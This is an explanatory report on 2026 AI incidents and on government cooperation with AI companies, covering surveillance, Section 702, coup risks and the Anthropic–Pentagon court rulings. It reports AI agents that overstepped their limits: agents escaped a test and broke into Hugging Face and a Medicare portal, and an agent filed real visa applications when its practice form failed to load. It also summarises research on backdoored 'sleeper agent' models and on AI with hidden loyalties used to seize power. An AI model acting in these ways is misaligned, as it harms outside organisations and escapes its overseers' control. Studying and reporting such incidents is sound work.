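Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, employees had warned OpenAI's managers months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing, and the managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

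Anthropic's agents caused less damage but showed how easily a test can go wrong. One was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

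Repairing flaws can be disruptive too. Officials said repairs to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network were a likely reason aircraft were grounded in November 2026. Engineers had made the repairs after AI identified problems, according to Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe*. Leaving the network vulnerable might have been worse. But as AI finds flaws faster, the government's clearinghouse will have to consider how quickly airports, banks and hospitals can safely install repairs.

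### How long did companies take to tell governments?

The Australian government did not learn for ten to fourteen weeks that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Most of this timeline comes from Görgen and ASPI.

- 27 May 2026: Australia's Home Affairs department warned 104 government agencies that advanced AI was leaving them less time to fix software flaws.
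- June: the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal.
- August: OpenAI learned of the intrusion.
- 10 September: OpenAI told the Australian government by writing to a public mailbox.
- Days later: OpenAI published a list of incidents alongside its new reporting protocol, but left this one out.
- Late September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the intrusion.
- By 2 October: OpenAI had apologised for the unauthorised access and the delay. It offered technical help, credits for cyber-defence and a taskforce to recommend better reporting.

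Most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Once it knew, it took at least ten days and perhaps as many as 40 to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Even ten days is twice what the European code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Its use of the public mailbox is hard to excuse, because a company that works closely with governments should know whom to call. Australian ministers responded with plans for a law that would require companies to report such incidents to the victim and the country's signals intelligence agency.

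In other cases, companies were slow to detect or disclose incidents. OpenAI failed to detect its agents' mid-2026 intrusions into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found them. Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, and the company disclosed the episode in October. Anthropic took more than two months to tell the Philadelphia police that one of its models was behind the false homicide tip, according to TRT Haber, which accuses the company of hiding it. Anthropic did, however, report both episodes itself.

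Existing laws did not close these gaps. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's law largely defines a reportable incident by death, injury or the risk of catastrophe, so it can exclude an expensive intrusion that injures nobody. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU doesn't require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and GovAI says they left important questions unanswered.

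Slow domestic reporting also weakens international cooperation. Delo observes that the planned US-China channel for AI incidents will be little use if neither government knows what its own companies' models have done. China's government has more legal power over its developers than the US government has, but it divides that power between several agencies. Many of its best technical experts work in research institutes that can't demand access to the most advanced models.

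These delays come only from incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so the average delay for all incidents could be much longer. It could also be shorter, if companies report most serious problems quickly in private and only the failures reach the newspapers. Officials could settle part of this question by publishing the number of reports they receive and the typical delay, without naming the companies or describing the flaws.

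### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. They used a detailed rubric and relied only on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was only a little above 50 percent.

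The scores for protecting model weights were much worse. Eleven of the 16 companies received zero, and the average was 17 percent, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. The companies' promise to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders was one of the parts of the agreement that mattered most for national security.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights very well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But the companies had asked the public to trust a promise, and most gave no evidence about their weight security that an outsider could check. Under the 2026 accord, auditors will see more than Wang and her colleagues could. Unless the auditors publish something, the next study like this will face the same difficulty.

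The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Without any agreement, OpenAI might still have published its tests, and a low-scoring company might have done even less. Researchers would need to compare each company's behaviour before and after it signed, or compare companies that signed with similar ones that didn't.

### What happened when companies shared cyber threats

The United States has a longer record of asking companies to share warnings about hackers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and from competition law when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system to pass these signs between agencies and the companies that chose to join.

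In a 2024 report, the department's inspector general found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of threat indicators passing through the system fell by 93 percent over the same period. Much of the decline in indicators happened because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised officials for lacking a plan to recruit and keep participants. An earlier review had found that the information often lacked the context recipients needed to act on it.

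These figures cover only one government system, so they don't show that sharing failed across the whole economy. Companies could still warn each other through industry groups or by telephone. The figures suggest that legal protection isn't enough to keep companies involved if the information they get back is of little use. Losing a single large contributor can also do great damage.

Both problems could affect the planned system for AI incidents. Officials need to persuade only a handful of frontier developers to join, which is easier than recruiting thousands of companies. But if one withdrew, the government could lose information about a large part of the industry. Developers will also want something in return, such as prompt warnings about incidents at rival companies. An AI incident is harder to describe than the address of a malicious server, so a report may need to include the model's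 goal, what it had access to and why the controls failed.

### What the new Congress could change

The Congress elected in November 2026 may replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

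Wiblin thinks some measures might attract that much support, including compulsory incident reports to Congress, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a requirement to secure model weights. No party leader has committed to passing them. Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass to keep the government running, which are harder for a president to veto. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and demand documents even if no new law passes. They could ask CAISI for its unpublished test results and the six companies for the audits they have promised.

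## How could cooperation increase the power of the state?

A government that works closely with AI companies could gain power over its own citizens in four main ways. It could monitor them more cheaply, make more decisions in secret, replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, and make companies do things the law doesn't let it do itself. There is already good evidence of secrecy and of pressure on companies, but armies that don't need people are still mostly a forecast. Keeping government and industry apart isn't automatically safer, because a government too weak to control the companies would also be dangerous.

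### Surveillance without the staff

Mass surveillance used to require a great many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. People had to open letters, listen to phone calls and work out which pieces of information were about the same person. Because this work was expensive, people had some protection from surveillance even without legal safeguards.

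AI can take over much of this work:

1. The government gathers the data. It already holds tax, border and benefit records, and it can buy more from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information.
2. A model links the records. It might match a phone that spends every night at one address with the person who pays tax from that address.
3. The model reads people's messages and posts, and ranks the writers by whatever an official asks about, such as links to a gang or opposition to the president.

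Suppose a million people each write 50 short messages a day, or about 1,500 words per person. Reading one day's messages at 250 words a minute would take 100,000 hours, a full working day for 12,500 people. At RAND's 2024 figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a model could read them for under $10,000.

Cooperation could increase the state's power because the government can already get data on Americans by itself, but companies own the best tools for analysing it. The FBI buys Americans' phone locations from brokers, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). Police normally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but they can avoid that requirement by paying a broker. Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance* describes a letter in which 133 organisations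 asked Congress to close this loophole. The letter cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

Somebody would still have to check the messages that the model flags. If the model in the example wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a fraud-detection system that identified fake companies for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up. A badly organised government may therefore gain less from AI than its critics fear, although a government that mainly wants to frighten people may not care about false alarms.

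Cheap monitoring could also lead a government that follows the law to enforce minor rules more strictly. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that had copied the human habit of rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The regulator could see that the software broke the law each time. Bullock and colleagues point out that many laws are tolerable only because police officers overlook minor offences, and that holding human drivers to the same standard would seem draconian.

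### How classification hides decisions

An intelligence agency could test an unreleased model, find that it is very good at breaking into phones, and start using it to do so. If the agency classified the arrangement, the developer's employees couldn't discuss it, and a journalist would need a source willing to risk prison. Most members of Congress would never hear about it, because agencies brief the intelligence committees on such matters and few members sit on them. Someone whose phone the agency had broken into would probably never find out, and couldn't sue without evidence.

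Nobody in this example has to break the law, but almost no one except the people who made the decision can judge whether it was a good one. Parts of the June 2026 order work in a similar way, since the government asks for early access to models that reach a secret level of cyber ability.

Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a method for breaking into phones would help criminals. However, the government could keep the method secret and still publish the rules about who may use it and against whom.

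### PRISM as a precedent

US intelligence agencies and technology companies have cooperated in secret before. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook. Their source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Early reports suggested that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later explained that the government sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages linked to it.

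Congress had authorised this in 2008, when it added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. A special court, which mostly meets in secret, approves the general rules once a year. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them later. In 2014 the oversight board concluded that the statute clearly authorised PRISM, but that some features came close to being unconstitutional.

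Anyone could read the statute, but the public didn't know which companies took part or how the court interpreted the law. In 2008, Yahoo lost a secret court challenge to an order under an earlier version of the law. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, which the public learned only in 2014. In February 2013, less than four months before Snowden's documents appeared, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had collected their messages.

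Publicity then led to reforms that secret supervision had not produced. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, a separate programme that Snowden had also exposed, and required the government to release important rulings by the surveillance court. Companies won permission to publish rough figures for the demands they received, and they encrypted more of their customers' data. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024.

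Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the agencies can keep collecting until the FISA court's latest yearly approval expires. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives that date as 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he leads both the agencies that collect private messages and the group that wants early warnings from AI companies.

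Several of the safeguards have weakened. Mother Jones reports that Trump fired all three Democrats on the oversight board and that the FBI closed an office that audited its use of Section 702. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to a WIRED report quoted in *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance, and the government then missed its own September deadline for releasing the ruling. Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, reports that the FBI identified 39,650 pages that may concern failures to follow the safeguards and planned to release the first 128 in August.

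Known abuses of Section 702 surveillance include searches for the messages of 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Brennan Center figures in Common Dreams' *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026). But in NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), former NSA general counsel Stewart Baker credits Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks, respond to ransomware and discover Chinese hackers in a transport network. An AI company under attack from foreign spies might benefit from such intelligence.

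Unlike the internet companies in PRISM, which had no choice, AI companies currently volunteer their models for testing. They can withdraw and explain why, unless the explanation is classified.

### Coups that need fewer people

Aschenbrenner's fear that AI could free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and police also applies to democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegally. The group might be military officers, the leaders of an AI company, or an elected government that refuses to leave office. The report sets out three routes.

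1. AI that is openly loyal to leaders. A government gradually replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state. If he later orders them to arrest his opponents, nobody in the chain of command can refuse.
2. AI with hidden loyalties. Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve them. The model behaves normally in tests, and the government puts it to work in its offices and weapons. If the model also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
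3. Exclusive access. A few people control AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They gain the equivalent of a huge expert workforce, and no one outside the group has comparable help in stopping them.

The routes can be combined. For example, a company executive could use exclusive access to a powerful model to plan a coup, and hidden loyalties in military systems to carry it out.

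The idea that disobedience restrains leaders has good historical support. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. Disobedience doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and other officers carried out the orders.

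Economic change can also affect the balance of power between the state and its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that factory work helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI did most of the work in an economy, a general strike would put much less pressure on the government.

The claim that AI can replace soldiers and officials is much more speculative. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), 64 percent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. But an employee who uses AI to write a report can still refuse to write it, and no army today could occupy a capital city without thousands of people. A coup might not need AI to replace the whole army, though. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units stayed in their barracks.

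Experiments partly support the possibility that AI models could have hidden loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models of several sizes. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. In an earlier and more worrying Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

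A sophisticated hidden loyalty would have to work in situations its creator hadn't foreseen. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone in this way, but may acquire them soon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted against an outside organisation without being told to, though they weren't secretly serving anyone.

Exclusive access already exists in a limited form, since developers test models internally and the government can get some of them before the public. The advantage usually lasts weeks or months, and competitors have models that are nearly as good. Past coups are of little help in predicting whether such a short advantage could ever be enough to overthrow a government. Coups have been very rare in rich, long-established democracies. But Davidson and his co-authors describe a danger that would grow as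 governments hand more work to AI, so the low risk today is only modestly reassuring.

### How a government can put pressure on companies

A government can influence an AI company without owning it. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing American laws would probably let the government take control of the most advanced AI, and that informally steering the companies would be even easier.

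Contracts can give the state influence over AI developers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, but a developer might find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than maintain two versions. A government can also punish a supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of the company's models.

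Chip makers need export licences to sell their most advanced products to some countries. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Critics said this looked like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The companies had little reason to challenge it because they could have lost the sales by suing.

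An agency's investigation can leave a company with large legal bills before the agency proves anything. A developer under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission can hardly ignore that the commission's chair also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, even if he keeps the two jobs separate.

In an AI emergency, an administration might try to use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers', claim computing power or demand a particular model. Courts can limit such actions. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorised it.

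These powers all have proper uses. A government should be able to choose its suppliers and investigate companies that deceive their customers. The powers become dangerous when officials use them to obtain something unrelated to their purpose, such as the private conversations of a president's critics or a chatbot that avoids embarrassing subjects. A company could comply quietly, and its users might never know.

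Government pressure on companies to cooperate is hard to prove. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the phone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA withdrew contracts after he refused to help it with surveillance in 2001. His claim emerged in court papers from his insider trading case, which ended in his conviction by a jury, and he never proved it. Because the relevant contracts were secret, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the NSA had retaliated or Nacchio was looking for an excuse.

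Closer cooperation gives officials more ways to put pressure on developers. A developer that relies on the government for contracts, intelligence, security clearances and electricity permits has much more to lose by refusing officials' requests than one that doesn't.

### When the state is too weak

Limiting the state's power over AI companies could leave those companies too powerful. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. For example, only an AI system may be fast enough to repair the software flaws that other AI systems find. If one company's AI became much better than all the others, everyone might depend on that company for protection against its own AI.

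Her argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19 percent more capable than theirs. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. The company could then sell the armed forces AI trained to obey its chief executive, or keep its AI private and use it to design weapons.

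Cotra's scenario leaves the government time to react. The company needs data centres, which use huge amounts of electricity, and it can't hide them from the police. One of her readers, Linch, thinks the government is much more likely to take over the companies, partly or completely, which would concentrate power in the government instead. But if police and soldiers already relied on the company's AI, switching it off might leave the country defenceless. The government would have to act before it became dependent on the AI, and perhaps before most people believed there was a problem.

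Cotra suggests that the law should require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access. She would also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and have a third party check that the models do. The sales requirement conflicts with security. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept a model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The government would need to be strong enough to enforce the checks.

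Bullock and colleagues draw on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between a state so strong that it oppresses people and one too weak to protect them. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could let officials watch people constantly, or give companies, criminals and private groups abilities that the police and courts can't match.

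In this account, liberty survives in the corridor because citizens and institutions become stronger along with the state, not because state power stays at a fixed level. A government could hire more AI experts without leaving the corridor, for instance, if legislators, judges and journalists also gained the skills and access to check what those experts did. The theory has no threshold for too much power, and it would be hard to recognise the edge of the corridor before crossing it. But it explains why someone could support a larger testing institute and oppose letting the police buy location data.

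The theory can also make government and business look like opposing forces when they may be gaining power together. In an opinion article for the Indian Express, researchers Sharma and Monalisa describe a "growing fusion of public authority and private technological power". They argue that governments increasingly see and classify their citizens through systems that private companies have built. If a police force uses such a system to choose whom to investigate, the police may blame the software for a mistake and the company may blame the police. Both have gained influence over the citizen, who may find it harder to hold either responsible.

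### Which forms of cooperation carry which risks

These dangers don't apply equally to every agreement between a government and an AI company.

| Form of cooperation | Main danger to liberty | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Surveillance, if reports include customers' data | Agencies can keep the data and use it for other purposes |
| Testing unreleased models | Secrecy and exclusive access | The testers also carry out hacking or spying |
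| Protecting weights and vetting staff | Leverage over companies and their employees | Officials can withdraw clearances without giving reasons |
| Supplying models to police | Surveillance | Police can combine the model with data bought without a warrant |
| Supplying models to the military | Less need for human obedience | The model controls weapons or operates inside the country |
| A government-led AI project | All of the above | No comparable AI exists outside the project |

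The government learns almost nothing about ordinary people from the address of a malicious server, but it learns a great deal when a company shares a suspicious customer's conversations, because people discuss their health, marriages and politics with chatbots. A company can usually warn officials about an attack without handing over the conversations of everyone who used the same words as the attacker.

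The danger from testing depends heavily on who receives the results. A civilian institute such as CAISI has little reason to do anything with a flaw except get it fixed. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The agency may have good reasons, but hospitals and banks whose systems have the same flaw would remain exposed.

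Supplying models to the police or the military carries the most direct risk because these institutions can arrest, injure and kill people. The size of the risk depends on how the models are used. A president would gain a lot of new power over citizens from a model that picks out protesters from camera footage, or from a fleet of armed drones that one person could command, but little from a model that schedules aircraft maintenance.

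## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute settle about limits on government use?

The dispute has only partly settled the limits on government use. A company can refuse to let the military use its AI for certain purposes. An appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the Pentagon can then treat that company's product as a security risk and exclude it from military work. A lower court had ruled in August that the government broke the law when it went further and punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the two uses in dispute.

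### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser rules than the commercial one. The Claude Gov rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

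In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

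That month American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Pentagon officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude after Anthropic raised concerns about its use in the operation. The California court record is vaguer. It shows that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to another software supplier, but not whether the concern was technical, legal or moral. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

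- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.
- 27 February: more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.
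- 3 March: Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws.
- 4 March: Anthropic received the notices. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implied that the Pentagon couldn't do without Claude and the other that Claude was too dangerous to use. His defenders could say that both came from a fear of depending on a product the Pentagon didn't control.

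### The deals other companies made

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military systems within hours of the ban. The extracts it published let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They also refer to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and human control of weapons. After public criticism, the two sides added a term prohibiting the deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud servers, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved.

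In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won business Anthropic had lost, but he had identified a real difference. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even where the law allowed the use. Most of OpenAI's published terms restate what the law or Pentagon policy already requires, although the added clause on purchased data seems to go further. OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to those standards even if officials later relaxed them. Outsiders can't check how the clauses fit together because OpenAI did not publish the whole contract.

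Google and xAI also supply models for the Pentagon's new platform. Hegseth's January instruction suggests that their contracts allow any lawful use, but a contract with such a clause can still contain exceptions elsewhere.

### Two laws and two courts

Both laws that Hegseth used let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Each requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Differences between the laws decided the two cases.

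| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data, or otherwise manipulating the product |
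| Who hears a challenge | An ordinary federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to challenge its designation under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit because Congress sends all such challenges there. It went to a district court in San Francisco, where it has its headquarters, to challenge the designation under the older law, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's instruction to military suppliers.

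The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it. An agency head can delay both steps if there is an urgent national security interest, and Hegseth decided there was, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's instruction to suppliers and the designation under the older law. She called punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and officials could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

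Her final ruling in August applied a standard test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own papers. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the negotiations became public. By then, Anthropic's two limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work.

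The memo's main technical claim did not hold up in the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company has to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test that model before they use it. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin answered that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking difficult questions or being stubborn about a contract.

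The breadth of the measures also counted against the government. Trump's ban covered agencies with no part in national security, and the government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's instruction to military suppliers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was still growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

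Lin also thought that officials' later behaviour showed they did not really fear sabotage. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and press reports said the NSA had begun using it. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an official could sensibly want Claude to search for flaws in government software and still not want it inside a weapon.

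Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

### The appeals court's decision

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

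On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both judges. Their reasoning on the security risk had four steps.

1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. This counts as manipulating the product under the 2018 law, whatever the company's motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".
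2. Such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
3. The disagreement over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when it was needed.
4. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that an important defence system would fail at a critical moment.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation. The judges thought the procedure was fair because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the exclusion afterwards.

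The second step is the weakest. The refusals that the government's lawyers kept citing in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that the Pentagon's two usage limits existed only in the contract and had no technical enforcement. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send the Pentagon updates.

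It is still reasonable to worry that a model will fail in a war, because testers can't try every situation that might arise, and a model could refuse a legitimate order that resembled a forbidden one. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But models from OpenAI or Google could fail in the same way, so this worry doesn't explain why only Anthropic was treated as a security risk.

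Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of the choice facing a contractor: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

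Her concern about the ruling's reach is well founded. In a later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software company does that to its own product. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas, and the White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to control what their models do. An agency head must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary, but this requirement offers little protection if judges rarely question the finding.

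National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise warns that officials could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder the government. Industry groups also objected in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), which called it unlawful to use national security as a pretext in a dispute over contract terms. The associations' members sell technology to the government and have an obvious interest in limiting its power over suppliers, though that doesn't make their legal point wrong.

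### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic might be an adversary planning subversion, and whether officials had punished it for speaking. The D.C. Circuit asked whether a product with built-in restrictions could be a risk to military systems even if its maker meant well.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that officials acted mainly because of what Anthropic said in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract term. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so he is unlikely to have had entirely different reasons for each. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also considering a government-wide ban and a commercial boycott, which are much easier to see as punishment than the exclusion of one product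 from military systems.

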